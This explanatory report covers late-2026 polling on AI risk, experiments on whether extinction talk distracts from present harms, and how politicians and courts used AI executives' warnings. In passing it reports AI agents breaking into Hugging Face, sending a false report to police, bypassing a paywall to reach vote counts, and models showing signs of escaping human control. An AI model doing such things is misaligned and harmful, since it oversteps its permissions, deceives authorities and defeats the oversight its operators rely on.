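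On its own, trust in government had almost no connection with support for either policy. People who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies, and the two kinds of trust were linked to support in opposite directions, so they offset each other. Among people with the same levels of trust in the companies and in AI who also saw the same amount of risk, those who trusted the government more were somewhat more supportive of regulation. This effect is less certain than it looks, because two of the three questions in the government trust score asked whether governments had the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the effect on support for slowing AI fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

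A single survey can't show which attitude causes which. Someone who already wants AI banned may be quicker to call it dangerous. The survey is also more than three years old, and its many questions about risk may have influenced the answers.

The results still help to explain why distrust of AI leaders hasn't weakened support for the rules that some of them request. People have to trust an executive before they will let the company manage the danger, but to support regulation they only have to believe the danger is real. Distrust of the executive may even increase their support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from a group that advocates regulation, found that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones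 by 62% to 24%.

Distrust of government could weaken that support. In May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Quinnipiac's question mentioned "independent" standards without specifying who would set them, which probably made it easier for people who distrust both companies and officials to agree.

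A poll's wording can considerably change how much support it finds for a policy. AIPI found that 57% of voters supported banning local data centers, but only 38% did when they could choose safety standards instead. Quoting only the first figure would overstate how many people want a ban.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Polls about trust don't show whether a warning persuades fewer people because it comes from the head of an AI company. To find out, researchers would have to give randomly assigned groups the same warning but tell each group it came from a different person, such as a chief executive, a professor or an employee who had quit. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes fairly close. In that experiment, people answered a survey before and after reading a packet of articles, one version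 of which described severe risks to society, but the researchers varied the content of the articles and not the speaker.

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing whether the speaker matters. In late July and August 2026, it held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions to scripts as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

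In the second round, Engagious used the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face instead of the three men. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible, and people began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The incident evidently persuaded these groups more than the company leaders' warnings had, which is some evidence against the theory that chief executives can frighten the public at will.

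Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. The later script replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country.

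A speaker who doesn't run an AI company can sometimes change minds, at least in a receptive audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. Afterward, the typical attendee put the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power at 70%. The attendees had chosen to come, and no comparison group heard a different talk, so the results are weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

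### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry mainly that people who believe the warnings will ignore the risks AI poses today, a claim often called the distraction hypothesis. In 2023, the editors of the journal Nature urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The hypothesis is one of the few claims in the debate that researchers have tested by experiment.

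*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

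The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three studies, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the rating was slightly higher than in the control group, a difference that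 could easily be due to chance.

Participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich (2025) quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. That conclusion is suitably cautious, and more cautious than the paper's title.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they can't rule out an effect from years of news coverage. Participants could also give extinction and discrimination ten points each without choosing between them, but a legislature has limited time to divide among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, regulators and the political agenda.

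Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. By contrast, the message that worked best in Engagious' focus groups began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face break-in, and only after that raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity.

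## What have politicians and courts made of the warnings?

In the autumn of 2026, many politicians and lawyers quoted AI executives without trusting them. A left-wing senator, a Republican attorney general and a group of consumer advocates each cited the industry's own words as grounds for stopping it. Others cited some of the same words as proof that the companies had formed an illegal cartel.

### Sanders and the people who "admit" it

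Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill the week before Jacob Coxon resigned. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that surpass human cognition and can resist attempts to shut them down. It would also halt development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator set safety rules. No frontier AI company has asked for anything so strict.

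Coxon's warning therefore didn't inspire the bill, but Sanders used it at once. On September 9 he wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Other insiders besides Coxon and Evan Hubinger also wrote about the danger that week. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that stopping AI from killing everyone had been "literally my day job". Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no single company or country could solve the problem.

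The word "admit" fits an employee such as Hubinger better than it fits a chief executive who may gain from looking responsible.

William Lawrence, who had won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August, repeated Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" and called for a pause on new AI models and data centers. He said even a 5% chance of a bioweapon, AI-backed authoritarian rule or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too much. That is lower than most company leaders' estimates, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone's exact p(doom). The companies say they can't stop on their own because of competition, which Lawrence gave as the reason the federal government has to stop them.

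### Trump, from "hoax" to "guardrails"

On September 14, two days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Trump's choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he sees AI mainly as a national security issue.

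In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

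Trump's tone changed more than his policy. Guardrails can be voluntary, and he had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). It is hard to tell why his tone changed, because by late November he had heard the executives' warnings but had also seen more AI break-ins come to light and his party lose both houses of Congress.

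### What analysts expect of the new Congress

Democrats take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer judged in its analysis of the midterms that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. Without his signature, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

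Congressional committees can hold hearings without the president's consent. They can summon Amodei, Altman or the researchers who work for them, and lying to a committee is a crime. An executive who has told the public that there is a 25% chance of disaster may have to explain under oath what he meant by that number and what the company has done about the danger. He would be taking a greater risk by giving the warning there than in an essay or a podcast.

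### The lawsuit of November 12

On November 12, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the suit as an attempt to stop further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

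The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice that breaks another law generally violates this one too, and a judge can order the business to stop. For this, the nonprofits invoke public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community's health or interferes with its use of property. Swenson reports that they count computer systems as property.

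Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

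Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice they challenge has caused them to lose money or property. That is hard for a charity to show when the harm it fears is a future catastrophe. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer over a policy that the association's staff had spent time responding to. The companies will probably reply that campaigning against AI is part of these groups' normal work.

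Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. By November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no formal response from any of the companies and no court ruling.

### How the warnings became evidence

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the break-in at Hugging Face and several stranger incidents, including an AI agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It then turns to the companies' predictions. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", the nonprofits write, adding that science and independent experts support the companies' claims.

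The nonprofits sued the industry in an unusual way, by quoting public blog posts, interviews and a share prospectus. When American states sued tobacco companies in the 1990s, they relied heavily on internal documents to show what the companies had privately known. The nonprofits even quoted Mark Zuckerberg, who plays the danger down but has acknowledged that people must make sure superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us".

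The quotations are less useful in court than they look in a newspaper, as the table shows:

| Source | What the nonprofits quote | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | He wrote it before OpenAI existed |
| Musk, 2014 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | SpaceX was then a rocket company with no AI models to sell |
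| Amodei, 2025 | About a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | It is a guess with no date, and he gave a 75% chance that things go well |
| Google DeepMind paper, 2025 | AGI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity" | It describes a possibility, not a product |
| Anthropic's amended S-1, November 2026 | A catastrophe might be too big for the whole insurance industry to cover | It describes the size of a disaster, not its likelihood |

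Anthropic filed the amended S-1 on November 10. It included a warning meant to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, and two days later that warning was evidence in a different kind of lawsuit.

### When a forecast counts as an admission

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its contents are true. They make an exception when the other side uses a defendant's own statements. In California, this exception also covers statements by people a company has authorized to speak on the subject, normally including its chief executive. Amodei's remarks about AI since he founded Anthropic could therefore probably be used as evidence against the company.

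Altman's remarks from 2015 are harder to use against OpenAI because he made them before the company existed and so couldn't have been speaking for it. The nonprofits accurately call him OpenAI's "now-CEO", which concedes that he didn't hold the position then. They also sued only the companies, whereas Florida has sued Altman personally, so his old statements may be easier to use in Florida's case.

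Employees' statements may be hard to use in court for a different reason. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would probably help the nonprofits more than any percentage estimate of the risk. Federal courts generally accept what employees say about their own work as evidence against their employer. But the nonprofits chose a California state court, where the rule is narrower, and Anthropic could argue that Hubinger was speaking for himself on social media.

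Even a statement that a court admits as evidence isn't conclusive. The company can explain it or call experts to contradict it. Amodei could testify that his 25% estimate is only a guess, and a judge could reasonably give it little weight as proof that disaster is coming.

It is much better proof of what Amodei believed, which can matter in a nuisance case. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling over lead paint because the companies, or their predecessors, had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. A chief executive who has warned about a danger for years can hardly say he was unaware of it. The companies could still argue that knowing about a possible future risk is different from knowing that a product is poisoning children.

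To win an injunction, the nonprofits must also usually show that harm is already happening or is likely, and a forecast without a date is weak evidence of that. The break-ins are stronger evidence because they have happened repeatedly, but they support a narrower order, such as a ban on testing AI agents with live internet access, better than a freeze on all new models.

The companies will find it awkward to argue that the danger is speculative, because the nonprofits can quote essays by the companies' own leaders. A safer defense is that legislators should decide the question. California judges can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to settle complicated policy, and a judge in San Francisco may not want to decide how fast AI should develop. A California judge also has no power over Chinese developers, so the companies could still make the race argument if they lost.

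### Florida takes Altman at his word

Florida had used the warnings in court six weeks earlier. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint was mostly about present harms, such as encouraging suicide and helping mass shooters. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleged that OpenAI had pursued the AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT".

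On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state's description of a "reckless, unacceptably risky product". Uthmeier also said the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology, according to Perry's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

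His lawyers argued that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" such an order. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote that OpenAI and Altman had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Odysseus, whose crew bound him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Uthmeier said that if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down, he could join the request.

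Florida's argument is clever, but it misstates what Altman endorsed. He had supported a slower pace for the whole industry, while Florida wanted to restrain only OpenAI, leaving Anthropic, Google and xAI free to overtake it. Under the race argument, that is exactly what a careful company should fear. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made a similar point in reply, saying that policies should cover the entire industry and "not just one company".

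He also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If so, the company and the state disagreed mainly about who would decide when to start again. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. Tuoi Tre News reports that they want to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. The reported claims are about injured users, not executives' forecasts, but insiders' statements bear on what the order they want would mean in practice. Samuel Marks of Anthropic has written that developers have no method that can robustly align an AI system. If that is also true at OpenAI, the order would in effect ban the company from developing self-improving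 AI.

### A slowdown as an illegal agreement

Some plaintiffs object to the proposed slowdown rather than the danger. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google in federal court. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, and asked to represent other subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that their main evidence is Amodei's September essay and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day. They also cite the July letter in which AI company employees described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

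Altman had written that weekend that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC7 reported. The subscribers argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to a very similar slowdown, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

To win, they have to prove an agreement. Rivals who separately decide to do the same thing haven't broken antitrust law, and when the executives publicly praised an essay, they said little about who would slow down or by how much. The July letter is even weaker evidence, because its signatories were asking Washington to act, and American law protects companies that ask the government for rules, even rules that would limit competition.

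However, fear of AI may not be a defense if there was an agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust risk in his essay.

The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also thinks AI "could kill us all". He blames the danger partly on letting powerful companies decide safety questions through private agreements. His clients and the nonprofits cite the same fear to support nearly opposite demands. A court order or a law from Congress could satisfy both groups, because it would not be a private agreement.

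### Paris and Beijing

Foreign governments have been less likely to quote the companies. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

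None of those commitments relies on an executive's forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the commitments were much weaker than the mandatory tests Amodei had been asking for since June. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta's absence fits Zuckerberg's views, but Google's is more surprising, since Hassabis had backed a slower pace two months earlier.

China's first response to Amodei was hostile. On September 14, ABC7 linked to a story headlined "Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development". But in November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026),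 Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

The reported argument starts from how the models behave rather than from what Amodei or Altman says about them. Any link to the companies is indirect, through OpenAI's and Anthropic's own incident reports. Much of what people know about AI systems escaping control comes from these reports, and a Chinese theorist can use them while rejecting Amodei's politics.

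### Witnesses with something to gain

The insiders' warnings clearly made intervention easier to argue for. Sanders, Uthmeier and the nonprofits did not first have to overcome an industry's denial that there was a problem, and they could answer the complaint that outsiders don't understand the technology.

The insiders' financial interest also gave opponents a way to dismiss their warnings. David Sacks could call a company's request for rules a bid for regulatory capture, which would have been harder to say about a professor's. The subscribers could present a safety proposal as a conspiracy for the same reason. In court, a company's warnings can hurt it, because judges let plaintiffs use a defendant's words against it. Nobody at Anthropic gains when Public Citizen quotes the company's prospectus.

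The timing suggests that neither effect has changed many minds in politics. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill before Coxon spoke, and Trump had favored light regulation long before he called the fear a hoax. The warnings mostly gave both sides better material for their arguments. Sacks's charge may have reduced Amodei's influence somewhat, but there is little sign that it much weakened support for regulation, since most Americans distrust AI companies and want rules anyway.

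The companies' interest matters more when the debate is about what a law should contain. Sanders can believe Amodei about the danger without adopting his bill, and the draft that leaked from Anthropic in October gave legislators good reason to judge the warning and the bill separately. Officials who already had powers to act have relied less on forecasts. Bot Mutiny cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and the European Union's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information in the autumn. Both agencies asked about incidents that had already happened.
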